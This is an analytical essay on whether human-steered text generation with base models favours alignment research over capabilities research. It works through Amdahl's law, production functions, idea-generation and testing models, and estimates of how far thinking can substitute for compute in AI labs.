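# Do compute-limited and idea-limited research gain equally from human-steered text generation?

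## What is the argument, and who made it?

In human-steered text generation, a person writes or brainstorms with a language model by sampling many continuations of a text, picking or editing the best, and continuing from there. Some people in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, hope this practice will help their field more than capabilities research, which tries to make AI systems more able. They reason that capabilities researchers mostly wait for engineering and for compute (the processing power used to train models and run experiments), while alignment researchers mostly lack good ideas. Because a brainstorming partner supplies ideas but not compute, they conclude that alignment research should gain more.

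The argument depends largely on human-steered text generation speeding up alignment research more than capabilities research. If it sped up both equally, alignment researchers would get their results sooner, but they would also need them sooner, because powerful systems would arrive earlier. They therefore want a differential gain, the amount by which a tool speeds up one field more than another. A tool that made alignment research 30 percent faster and capabilities research 10 percent faster would have a differential gain of 20 percentage points in alignment's favour. If those percentages were reversed, the tool would do harm.

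The argument grew out of two discussions. The first began with a February 2023 essay by Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus, and was about human-steered text generation. The second took place in 2025 in the comments under a post by Michael Dickens, and was about AI labour in general.

### Base models and branching

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, describe the loop that turns these probabilities into prose. The program draws one token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model, and repeats. Because the draw is random, a second run from the same opening usually produces a different text. Keeping both runs and generating several continuations of each produces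 a tree of texts with a common root.

*First Cloth* (2026) records a very small tree of this kind. The opening was "The two of them sat at the loom, human and machine," and the most probable next word was "working", at about 15 percent. From there the model wrote a romance between a woman and a machine. A second draw produced "as", which had a probability of about 2 percent, and that one word was enough to change the genre, leading to a story about a boy whose loom grows into a computer.

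The model in that example was a base model, meaning a language model trained only to predict text and not yet tuned to act as an assistant. OpenAI's page for *davinci-002* describes its base models as able to generate language or code but "not trained with instruction following", which makes them awkward to use. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (ukc10014, Jozdien and Kees, 2023), a beginner's introduction to the subject, reports that a base model may respond to a short question by repeating it, asking another question or changing the topic. The model learned from web pages, and a page that opens with a question can continue in any of these ways. Users therefore set a scene instead of giving an order. For example, they might write the first lines of a dialogue in which an expert is already discussing the problem, and let the model continue.

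Tuned assistants answer politely at the first request, but enthusiasts put up with this because, they say, tuning narrows the range of what a model writes. *The Compleat Cybornaut* describes tuned models that give similar answers to the same prompt, even at a high temperature setting, which gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being chosen. Users call this mode collapse. Choosing among ten attempts is useful only if they differ, but it can then be well worth the time even if most are bad. Suppose one continuation in twenty contains something worth keeping. Ten samples then have a 40 percent chance of including at least one such continuation (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a hundred samples have a chance of over 99 percent. This calculation assumes that the samples are independent and that the user recognises a good one on sight.

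Base models have become harder to get from the large companies. OpenAI's *Deprecations* list gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for davinci-002 and babbage-002. The practice continues, since people can run openly released models on their own computers.

### Loom, step by step

janus began in the summer of 2020 with AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that was then the only public way to use GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year. The game showed one continuation at a time, and each retry took about 15 seconds. janus found that the first continuation was usually far worse than what a lucky retry would bring, so janus built a web page that displayed up to a dozen at once, and then, with direct access to GPT-3, a program called Loom. Reynolds and McDonell describe an interface of the same design, which they tested with five users on fiction. A session goes roughly like this:

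1. The user writes an opening and sets the model, the temperature, the length of each continuation and how many continuations to request.
2. The program sends the text to the model and attaches each continuation that comes back as a new branch of the tree.
3. The user compares the branches, chooses one, and perhaps changes a word or adds half a sentence.
4. The user requests a new batch from the end of the chosen branch, or from any earlier point in the tree. The model receives the whole text of that branch, as far as its input limit allows.
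5. The rejected branches stay in the tree until the user deletes them, so a dead end costs only a step back.

*The Compleat Cybornaut* reports that participants in a 2023 research camp requested five to ten continuations near the root of the tree, where variety is most useful, and fewer than three deeper in. They kept the temperature between 0.5 and a little over 1, because text generated above 1.5 was mostly gibberish. janus requested anywhere from under five continuations to over a hundred when none were satisfactory, and rarely let the model write more than a paragraph before choosing again. janus's largest tree was about 10,000 pages long, and its longest branch was about 300.

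A person who only picks among continuations is still steering, because each chosen passage becomes part of the text that the model continues and so changes the odds of everything after it. Picking one continuation out of eight carries three bits of information. Twenty such picks single out one path among 8²⁰, about a billion billion, though the user may have typed nothing after the opening. janus called the procedure "manual iterative rejection sampling", in which the user samples continuations, throws away those that fail, and repeats from what remains.

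How much the person contributes depends partly on the software. Reynolds and McDonell found that when an interface made it easy to request text and hard to edit it, users became passive and relied almost entirely on what the model wrote. They also noticed that branching is of little use where the model puts over 99 percent of its probability on one token, since every alternative is likely to be nonsense. Their remedy was to branch only where the probability is spread over several tokens.

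### The 2023 essay

In *Cyborgism*, Kees and janus (2023) proposed turning human-steered text generation into a programme for alignment research. They used "cyborg" to mean a person and a model working as one system in which only the person has goals. Connor Leahy of Conjecture, an AI safety company, came up with the name, and several people there helped develop the idea.

They wrote it partly in answer to OpenAI, which had recently published a plan to hand more and more alignment work to AI assistants under human supervision. That plan leads eventually to an automated researcher, an AI agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments and revises the ideas without a person steering each step. Kees and janus thought that even working toward one was dangerous. The models of the time were poor at pursuing goals, staying coherent over long documents, keeping to the facts and behaving reliably. They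 argued that making a useful assistant would require fixing these faults, and that each fix would bring a dangerous autonomous agent closer, so little time would remain to use the assistants once they were good.

So they proposed to use the model's faults instead of fixing them. A model that wanders is easy to redirect. Because it has no record of the user's last three months of work, it can provide a fresh approach to the problem, and because it is erratic, it will sometimes write something better than a reliable model would. The person supplies what the model lacks, chiefly a purpose and a memory of what the work is for.

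Kees and janus listed three ways the programme could fail. First, it might not work well enough to matter. They conceded that most of the evidence for it was anecdotal, and janus reported that GPT-3 had helped little with alignment research directly, though greatly indirectly. Second, work on making models more useful might turn into ordinary capabilities research. Third, the tools might work, and capabilities researchers might adopt them.

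The last of these is the dual-use problem, where the essay compares the two fields. Its authors define capabilities research as research that directly improves what AI systems can do and so brings powerful autonomous agents nearer. Their practical test is whether the work shortens the time left to solve alignment. In daily practice, they say, capabilities research is more empirical and more openly mathematical, gets feedback faster, and advances largely by trial and error. They describe alignment research as wordier, more philosophical, and often without contact with reality, but they exempt some directions, such as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations go on inside a neural network.

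One explanation they consider is that alignment research is pre-paradigmatic, meaning it lacks agreed problems, methods and standards of success. For example, a capabilities researcher can test a new training recipe by training a small model with it and comparing the scores. But an alignment researcher who wonders how people could supervise a system whose work they cannot check must first decide what would count as an answer.

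Kees and janus expected by default that any tool they built would serve capabilities research as well as alignment research, even though text generation might seem better suited to alignment, the more verbal field. They called dual use "the weakest link in the cyborgism threat model" and said it was what worried them most. They argued that the usual picture gives capabilities researchers too much credit. The mathematics in capabilities papers often only sketches an intuition, and progress comes because somebody tried something and it happened to work. If researchers have come this far without much understanding of intelligence, better thinking might help them a great deal too.

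They relied instead on controlling who gets the tools. They suggested avoiding public demonstrations and ready-to-use products and, if that was not enough, keeping the work closed or abandoning it. They recognized that the milder measures are flawed because the better a method works, the harder it is to keep private. In the essay, they describe finding techniques useful only for alignment as a hope and a topic for future study.

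The essay also doesn't claim that compute limits capabilities research. A reader could infer this, since trial and error takes compute, but Kees and janus don't. Their remark about faster answers could even count against the hope for a differential gain, because a field that learns within days whether an idea worked can make use of many mediocre ideas, which may overwhelm a field with no such check.

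### The 2025 discussion

The claim about compute comes from a different source, Michael Dickens's *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* (2025). Dickens criticised a plan that he found at Google DeepMind and Anthropic and in the writings of several individual researchers. The plan is to build AI that is good enough to do AI research but still too weak to threaten humanity, and then to have it solve alignment. Dickens doubted that companies would use the AI this way. They assign only a small minority of their human staff to alignment, and he saw no reason why they would treat human-level AI differently.

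One commenter replied that a small share might be enough. Suppose a company devotes 5 percent of its resources to alignment and continues to do so once it has AI researchers. If the AI multiplies the company's research labour a hundredfold, the alignment team's labour grows a hundredfold too. The result then depends on how much progress each field gets from the extra labour, and the commenter expected alignment to get more, for two reasons. Safety work currently seems shorter of labour than capabilities work does. A large part of it could also, in principle, be pure theory, which needs no compute, whereas purely theoretical capabilities research is harder to imagine. A hundred times as many capabilities researchers would have to share a supply of chips that had not grown a hundredfold.

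The same commenter also suggested that alignment might have a solution that keeps working as systems grow, while capabilities research looks like an endless series of better algorithms. If so, a burst of labour could finish alignment research but only advance capabilities research.

Dickens agreed that theory was probably underrated but pointed out that the companies did not seem to think so. Anthropic has said that it needs to build frontier models to do safety research on them. If Anthropic is right, alignment will also need more and more compute, and much of the supposed advantage disappears. Another commenter could not think of any safety experiment on the scale of training a frontier model, but quoted *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic interpretability paper, which estimates that finding every feature inside a model (roughly, every concept it represents) would take far more compute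 than training the model did. A third asked why a company would fund any alignment work beyond what it needs to stop misalignment from interfering with its products.

One commenter also objected to the categories. Much of what companies do after finishing the base model makes it both more useful and better behaved, and the commenter saw no clear point at which this work stops being safety research and becomes a commercial secret. The objection is fair, and it weakens any argument that treats the two fields as separate users of the same tool.

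The comment about labour comes closest to stating the argument in its general form, but labour includes more than having ideas. It also includes writing code, running experiments, checking results and reading the literature. A field can have plenty of untested ideas but be very short of engineers, and a brainstorming partner would do little for it. "Alignment is short of labour" therefore supports "alignment would gain from steered text generation" only if the missing labour is largely the work of having ideas.

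### The argument in five premises

Two definitions make the argument exact. A field is compute-limited if more experiments would speed its progress more than more ideas or labour would. It is idea-limited if better ideas would speed its progress more than more experiments or labour would. Both are comparisons, so a compute-limited field may still have some use for a good idea. With that understood, the argument needs the following:

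1. Capabilities research is compute-limited.
2. Alignment research is idea-limited.
3. Human-steered text generation supplies useful ideas.
4. Each field can pick out the good ideas from the bad.
5. In practice, the larger gain goes to alignment research.

No one in either discussion defends the whole list. The 2025 commenter was roughly assuming that capabilities research is compute-limited when they suggested that compute shortages might hit capabilities harder. Kees and janus don't address this, and their warning that capabilities researchers could benefit from better thinking suggests the opposite.

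Both sides offer some support for the claim that alignment is idea-limited. A pre-paradigmatic field lacks basic concepts, and new concepts are ideas. But such a field also lacks agreed tests, and it may need those first. The 2025 comment is only about labour.

Kees and janus are most direct about the premise that the ideas are useful. One of their core claims is that such models are "already useful for doing alignment research", and their main evidence is janus's testimony.

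Neither discussion argues for the premise that researchers in each field can tell good ideas from bad ones, although everything else depends on it. This premise concerns feedback quality, meaning how quickly and reliably researchers can tell whether an idea worked. Kees and janus worried that they might lack short feedback loops in their own project and spend their time on useless tools. *The Compleat Cybornaut* adds that a user who knows little about a subject will struggle to notice when the model has made something up. Everyone in a pre-paradigmatic field has this problem to some degree.

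The remaining question is who gains in practice. The 2025 commenter thought a constant share of resources might suffice, and Dickens doubted that companies would give alignment enough. Kees and janus relied on restricting access, which is no longer possible for the basic method. socketteer, in *loom*, has published a version of the program with instructions for running it on an ordinary computer, and others have written their own, including deepfates, in *textile*. Capabilities researchers can therefore already brainstorm this way. If alignment research is to gain more, it will have to be because the two fields differ in what they lack and in how well they can judge the model's output.

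## How much do more ideas help when something else is scarce?

Even if capabilities research is compute-limited and alignment research is idea-limited, making ideas easier to generate might help alignment far more than capabilities, slightly more, or no more. Neither the 2023 essay nor the 2025 comments established which. In the simplest calculation, alignment gains far more, but its advantage can shrink or reverse when better ideas are counted separately from more ideas.

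### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a rule, known as Amdahl's law, for how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. It applies equally well to research. Take a project that lasts one unit of time. Researchers spend a fraction f of that time finding ideas and the remaining 1 − f on everything else, such as writing code, waiting for experiments and checking results. Now give them a tool that makes finding ideas k times faster. That part takes f/k, the rest takes as long as before, and dividing the old duration by the new one gives

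speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose the tool makes finding ideas five times faster in both fields. If capabilities researchers spend a tenth of their time finding ideas, their project now takes 0.92 of its original time, so they work about 9 percent faster. If alignment researchers spend six tenths, theirs takes 0.52, so they work about 92 percent faster. With these illustrative shares, the tool's differential gain is 83 percentage points. Even if finding ideas took no time, capabilities researchers would work only 11 percent faster, compared with 150 percent for alignment researchers. A tool that made finding ideas only about 15 percent faster would give alignment researchers the same 9 percent gain that capabilities researchers get from the fivefold speedup.

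Writers on AI and science often use this reasoning to lower expectations. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5 percent of a project. Doing both a hundred times faster would then shorten the project by less than 5 percent. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, cite a similar calculation by the economist Chad Jones. Cognitive labour makes up about a third of GDP, so automating all of it without limit would raise output by only 50 percent, to 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5 times its current level. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, describes how AI cut the time for circuit layout in chip design from months to hours, but coming up with new ideas and testing finished chips remained bottlenecks.

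Amdahl's law assumes that the steps follow one another. If a researcher spends three days of a two-week training run deciding what to try next, cutting that to half a day doesn't start the next run any earlier. So f should include only the thinking that delays the other steps, which may be very little in a field where people spend a lot of time waiting for experiments. This helps the case for alignment.

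Amdahl's law also assumes that the project stays the same, which is a more serious problem. An idea that makes half the planned experiments unnecessary shortens the part of the project outside f, and the law has no term for that.

Amdahl's law also doesn't allow for a lab that changes how it spends its money. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025; this is Benjamin Jones, a different economist) gives a more general version. In its model, a lab divides a fixed budget among many research tasks, and its gain from AI depends on the share of tasks that AI can do, how good AI is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. If bottlenecks are absolute, so that extra work on one task never makes up for a shortage in another, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with k as the cost advantage of AI. If they are softer, both fields gain more. With the same shares and the same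 k, setting the bottleneck parameter to −0.4 raises the smaller gain from 9 to 14 percent and the larger from 92 to 140 percent. The gap widens, so the case for alignment doesn't depend on bottlenecks being absolute.

### How far thinking can replace compute

Economists usually describe partial replacement of this kind with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The one that comes up most in arguments about AI research is

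Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is compute and L is thinking. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to thinking, and ρ sets how easily each can replace the other. For convenience, today's values of K and L are set to 1, so today's Y is also 1.

The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace another. If thinking becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to compute, a lab that wants the most progress for its money will raise its ratio of thinking to compute by a percentage equal to the elasticity. Economists call two inputs complements if the elasticity is below 1 (ρ is negative). Each is then worth more when the other is plentiful, and a shortage of one limits what the other can do. They call the inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 (ρ is positive), in which case enough of one can make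 up for a lack of the other.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this function to AI research. One value it considers is ρ = −0.4, an elasticity of about 0.71, which comes from a study of American manufacturing. If α is 0.5 and compute stays fixed, ten times the thinking gives about 2.4 times the progress. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, so adding researchers without more compute can't raise the pace of progress above α^(1/ρ), or about 5.7, times its present level.

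The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. With α still at 0.5, it is 2 when ρ is −1, 32 when ρ is −0.2, and infinite when ρ is 0. Debates about whether automated AI research could run away are therefore mostly about ρ. Human-steered text generation depends much less on ρ, because nobody expects it to multiply a field's thinking by a million. If it doubled the thinking, progress would rise by 38 percent with ρ at −0.4, 40 percent with ρ at −0.2, and 41 percent with ρ at 0. The function is also most trustworthy for small changes, since Forethought points out that the economic estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold.

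The weight on compute, α, does matter at this scale. The table shows the pace of progress as a multiple of today's, with ρ at −0.4 and compute held fixed.

| Weight on compute (α) | Twice the thinking | Ten times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

A field with a weight of 0.8 on compute is compute-limited, because a small percentage increase in compute would speed it up four times as much as the same increase in thinking. A field with a weight of 0.2 is idea-limited, because the reverse is true. Doubling the thinking in both speeds up the idea-limited field by 71 percent and the compute-limited field by 13 percent. Similarly, in Jones's model, a small improvement in AI speeds up progress in proportion to the share of research spending that goes to machines.

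Extra thinking also reduces the shortage of ideas that made it valuable. A field with a weight of 0.2 stays idea-limited until its thinking has grown 32-fold, while a field with a weight of 0.4 is only mildly idea-limited and reaches that point at about 2.8-fold. After that, compute or whatever else K stands for becomes the tighter limit. So even if alignment is short of ideas today, how much it gains from extra thinking depends on the size of the shortage.

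### More ideas and better ideas

The arithmetic so far supports the argument, but it treats thinking as a single quantity. A tool might give a field more ideas or better ones, and in a compute-limited field these have very different effects.

A lab with enough compute for 100 experiments a month, where each experiment tests one idea and 5 percent of the ideas work, would get five successes a month. If it already had 100 ideas waiting, even 10,000 more of the same quality would add nothing, because the lab couldn't test them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that in science generally, when the cost of producing hypotheses falls towards zero and the cost of testing them doesn't, automated ideas "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench".

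Now suppose the tool improves the ideas the lab tests, without adding more, so that 10 percent work. The lab gets ten successes from the same 100 experiments. With its old ideas, it would have needed twice the compute to get that many. The more expensive the experiments are, the more this improvement is worth.

In the production function, making every experiment achieve twice as much has the same effect as doubling K. In the field with a weight of 0.8 on compute, this raises progress by 71 percent, compared with 13 percent from doubling the thinking. In the field with a weight of 0.2, the two figures are reversed. A tool that doubles the thinking therefore favours the idea-limited field by exactly as much as a tool that doubles the productivity of each experiment favours the compute-limited field.

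When compute is scarce, untested ideas are worth little, but knowing which idea to test is worth a lot. This is a serious problem for the simple argument that scarce compute makes ideas worth little. Kees and janus didn't do the arithmetic, but they warned that better thinking might help a field that had mostly advanced by trial and error.

A real tool may do some of both. Human-steered text generation turns many ideas into fewer, better ones, but only to the extent that the person can tell the better ideas from the worse ones.

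### Generating and testing in economic models

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, build the difference between having ideas and testing them into a model of research. A lab faces a huge set of candidates, such as molecules that might bind to a certain protein. A predictive model, which may be a scientist's intuition or an AI system, gives each candidate a probability of success. The lab tests the most promising candidate first and works down the list. It stops at the first success, or when the next candidate's chance of success is too low to justify the cost of the test. If the candidates worth testing have probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the chance that the search succeeds is

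1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

Say the lab can run 20 tests, and each of the top 20 candidates on its list has a 5 percent chance. The search succeeds 64 percent of the time and takes 12.8 tests on average. A better predictor that fills the top 20 places with candidates that have a 10 percent chance raises the success rate to 88 percent and cuts the average by about a third, to 8.8 tests. Adding more 5 percent candidates to the bottom of the list would not help, since the lab would never reach them.

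The effect on the lab's demand for tests is less clear. Better prediction can make more candidates worth testing, or it can rule out so many that the list gets shorter. *Superhuman science*, a paper by the same three economists, also finds that demand for testing can rise or fall, depending on the type of innovation. It rose in at least one case. Agrawal and colleagues report a 2024 study by Cavalli, which found that specialist laboratories responded to AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, by hiring more biologists to check and interpret its predictions. A capabilities lab with a better source of ideas might likewise want more compute.

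The value of extra ideas also depends on how quickly they can be tested. If each test takes a month, trying 20 candidates one at a time could take 20 months, so an impatient lab tests them all at once and pays for all 20 even if the first would have succeeded. If each test takes a day, the lab can test them one at a time, use each failure to improve its next guess, and stop when something works. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that research tends to settle into either slow tests run in parallel or fast tests run in sequence, and that better prediction may push a lab towards the fast pattern. They also conclude that good prediction and testing capacity are complements, meaning that improving either makes it more worthwhile to invest in the other. A field that can buy fast tests could therefore increase its lead over fields that can't.

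These results may not carry over to alignment, because the model assumes a fixed set of candidates, a probability for each, and a test that never passes a failure. Molecules and many choices in neural network design fit this description. *AI in Science* quotes the conditions that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sets for a problem AI can help with: a space too large to search exhaustively, a clear measure of success, and enough data to learn from. A pre-paradigmatic field may meet the first condition, but almost by definition it lacks the second. If so, AI that improves prediction would tend to help capabilities research first.

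The later model by Agrawal and colleagues implies a different result, a differential gain of zero. It divides research into finding a question, having an idea, designing a candidate solution and testing it, and it multiplies the productivities of the four stages to get the productivity of the whole. Low productivity at any stage lowers the total, but because the stages are multiplied, doubling a field's productivity at having ideas would double its output whether or not the field was short of ideas.

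This equality holds because the three economists explicitly assume that the team always has enough scientists to run every test it needs. In a compute-limited field, the equivalent assumption about compute fails. The product formula describes a field with spare testing capacity reasonably well but poorly describes a lab that queues for chips, so it doesn't refute the argument. It does show that the benefit of more ideas depends heavily on whether tests are scarce.

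### The capacity to judge

Alignment research may be short of time to assess ideas. For example, a research group that needs a working day to assess an idea properly can assess 20 a month. If one idea in 20 is good, the group finds one good idea a month. If a language model then gives it 200 ideas of the same quality, ten of them will be good, but the group will still assess only 20 and find one.

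The group can do better only if it can quickly find the best of the 200 ideas. Suppose a quick look lets through 80 percent of the good ideas and 10 percent of the bad ones. That leaves 8 good ideas and 19 bad ones, and fully assessing 20 of these 27 finds about six good ideas instead of one. But at ten minutes per idea, the quick look takes about four working days, which leaves time for 16 full assessments. These find between four and five good ideas, which is still a large gain. If the quick look is only slightly better than guessing, and lets through 60 percent of the good ideas and 40 percent of the bad, then 82 ideas remain, of which 6 are good. The group then finds about 1.2 good ideas a month, hardly more than it did without the model.

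The full assessment may also make mistakes. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that generate candidates and then verify them, distinguishes three situations. For a proof in a formal language, a computer program can check every step and never accepts a wrong proof. For a molecule, laboratory tests sometimes reject a good candidate or accept a bad one. For a new scientific hypothesis, a test may need years or an instrument that doesn't exist yet. The 27 ideas that survived the better of the two quick looks are an excellent shortlist if a reliable test comes next. If no test follows, the field ends up believing all 27, including the 19 that are wrong, and generating more ideas would add false beliefs as well as true ones.

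The same trade-off appears in management research. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) observe in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* that most organisations would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 100 decent ones. The quality of the idea an organisation chooses then depends on how many ideas it has, how good they are on average, how much their quality varies, and how well it can judge them.

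If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 10 ideas is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above, so each tenfold increase in the number of ideas helps less than the one before. More variety can help as much as more ideas. If one model's ideas have the same average quality as another's but a 63 percent larger standard deviation, its best of 10 is on average as good as the other's best of 100. This is the statistical reason why enthusiasts prefer base models to tuned assistants that keep giving similar answers.

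All of this assumes that people can recognise the best idea. If their ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, the idea they pick from 100 is on average only 0.75 standard deviations above the mean, about half of what a perfect judge would get from 10. Giving them 1,000 ideas raises this to just under 1. If the correlation were 0.6, they would get almost as much, 0.92, from only 10 ideas. In the experiment by Girotra and colleagues, the groups were weak judges of their own ideas.

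Each field's gain from human-steered text generation therefore depends on the number of ideas, their quality, and the field's capacity to judge them. Knowing that one field is short of compute and the other short of ideas isn't enough to say which gains more. The lab with 100 experiments is short of compute, yet a tool that raised its success rate from 5 to 10 percent would double its output. The group with 20 assessments has only one good idea a month, and ten times as many ideas of the same quality would still leave it with one, because it could assess only 20 of them.

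## Can better thinking replace compute in capabilities research?

A lab that chooses its experiments well needs fewer of them, so thinking can replace some compute. The elasticity of substitution measures how much, and two economists have tried to estimate it from the records of AI companies. Like most people who study the question, they wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could improve themselves faster and faster without more chips. The elasticity also affects how much a tool that only supplies ideas could help capabilities research.

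### Four companies, two estimates

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) use data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and 11 of them are for DeepMind.

The method relies on prices. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the decade. A company that can easily use compute in place of researchers should have responded by buying much more compute per employee, and a company that can't should have kept the ratio roughly where it was. If companies choose the cheapest mix that does the job, then

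ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage, r is the price of a unit of compute and σ is the elasticity. When wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, compute per employee should rise by σ percent.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Allowing for errors in their data raised the standard error to 0.66, but the estimate is still well above 1, so on this evidence compute and thinking are substitutes.

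They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. A technique that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so a useful test costs more as models grow. They counted these near-frontier experiments as

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

where x is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. In the regression, this means adding training compute as a control. The estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for data errors. The model rules out a negative elasticity, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, no amount of thinking can make up for missing experiments.

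### Why the estimates disagree

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper, wages stay the same, and a company responds by using a hundred times as much research compute per employee. The relative price has changed by a factor of 10 and the ratio of compute to labor by a factor of 10², so the elasticity of substitution is 2.

Now suppose the company's largest training runs have also grown a hundredfold. A near-frontier experiment needs a hundred times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much as before. If the company still runs the same number of these experiments per employee, the elasticity is 0. The company's spending is the same in both calculations, which differ only in whether they count units of compute or experiments.

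Whitfill and Wu think the data are better for the version with raw compute. But if that version were right, controlling for training compute shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed enormously. This counts against raw compute, but it doesn't establish that near-frontier experiments are the right unit, since adding a control to a badly specified regression can make the estimate worse.

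The near-frontier estimate also has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that fraction to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also makes research compute a constant multiple of training compute, which the regression controls for. The control variable therefore already contains the numerator of the ratio that the regression is supposed to explain. With training compute held fixed, the regression can only detect whether headcount moved with relative prices, which is weak evidence about experiments.

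The rest of the data is rough too. The headcounts include product and operations staff. Financial statements gave reliable wages for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018, but the other wages came from job advertisements, Glassdoor and similar sources. One critic calculated that the method puts OpenAI's recent research compute at about $30 million, but the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. An error of that size could bias the elasticity unless it is unrelated to relative prices, which nobody has shown.

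The raw-compute estimate is also unstable. It is 2.30 for DeepMind alone and 1.49 for data from 2020 onward. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, it drops to 0.89, which would make compute and thinking mild complements, though they call the results qualitatively similar. The near-frontier estimate stays near or below zero in all these checks.

The method also assumes companies had found the cheapest mix and that the elasticity stayed constant for a decade. A company that is hiring as fast as it can, or getting bulk discounts on chips, may be far from the cheapest mix. One commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold and doubling its chips only 1.18-fold, even though it spends more on chips than on researchers. If the elasticity is falling, a period in which thinking easily replaces compute could end in a stall, and an average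 over the past decade wouldn't show the decline.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive. Some forecasters assume an answer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats compute as the main bottleneck because this is plausible and simplifies the model, and its forecast is accurate only if the assumption holds.

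### The dispute between Epoch AI and Forethought

Before Whitfill and Wu's work, people arguing about compute had to use estimates from other industries. Epoch AI, a research group, argued that experiments and insight could well be complements in AI research, because inputs often are elsewhere in the economy. It knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it used the elasticity of about 0.7 from American manufacturing. At that level, it wrote, self-improvement without more chips would fizzle out before efficiency rose tenfold.

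Tom Davidson replied for Forethought with seven reasons to expect weaker bottlenecks. Three concern the estimates borrowed from manufacturing, which are messy, come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied little, and tend to cover short periods. Estimates over longer periods show more substitution between labour and capital, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around the input they have most of. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise a lab in days. These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't provide a better estimate.

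Davidson's next reason is that manufacturing studies measure the effect of having more workers, but research may depend more on having smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers what would happen if everyone at a lab became as good as its best employee, rather than its median one. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, and the best employees may be better at much more than having ideas. Still, if the guess is even roughly right, the quality of thinking matters a great deal to a lab that is short of chips.

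The fifth reason is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Davidson gives two answers to the objection that only near-frontier experiments count. Researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller runs. Algorithms also kept improving over the past ten years, even though training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute and so made near-frontier experiments scarcer.

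The second answer is weaker than it looks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that software improved while compute grew over this period, so some of the progress credited to software may have depended on the growth in compute. Steady progress while compute was growing quickly doesn't show that progress would continue if compute stopped growing.

Davidson also argues that the borrowed numbers imply an implausibly low limit on progress. With trillions of superintelligent researchers and today's chips, Davidson expects that AI software would improve more than ten times faster than now, and probably more than thirty times, because the researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the process. Davidson therefore puts the substitution parameter ρ between −0.2 and 0, but this range rests on an intuition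 about a situation nobody has seen.

The last reason is that there are several ways to improve AI, including small experiments, better data and better software around an existing model. A shortage of compute stops progress only if it blocks all of them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides some support: it catalogues 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates that developers limited to eight H100 chips, or to the total compute used to train GPT-2, could still have come up with half of them.

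However, an idea that takes little compute to develop may still take a lot to confirm. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other innovations help more at larger scale. The essay describes a comparison of a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called an LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ training operations and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ operations gives a gain of over 20,000 times, most of it from two changes. If that is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas came from a few old ones that became more effective as labs bought more compute. But the experiments stopped at around 10¹⁸ operations,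 so the extrapolation is very long.

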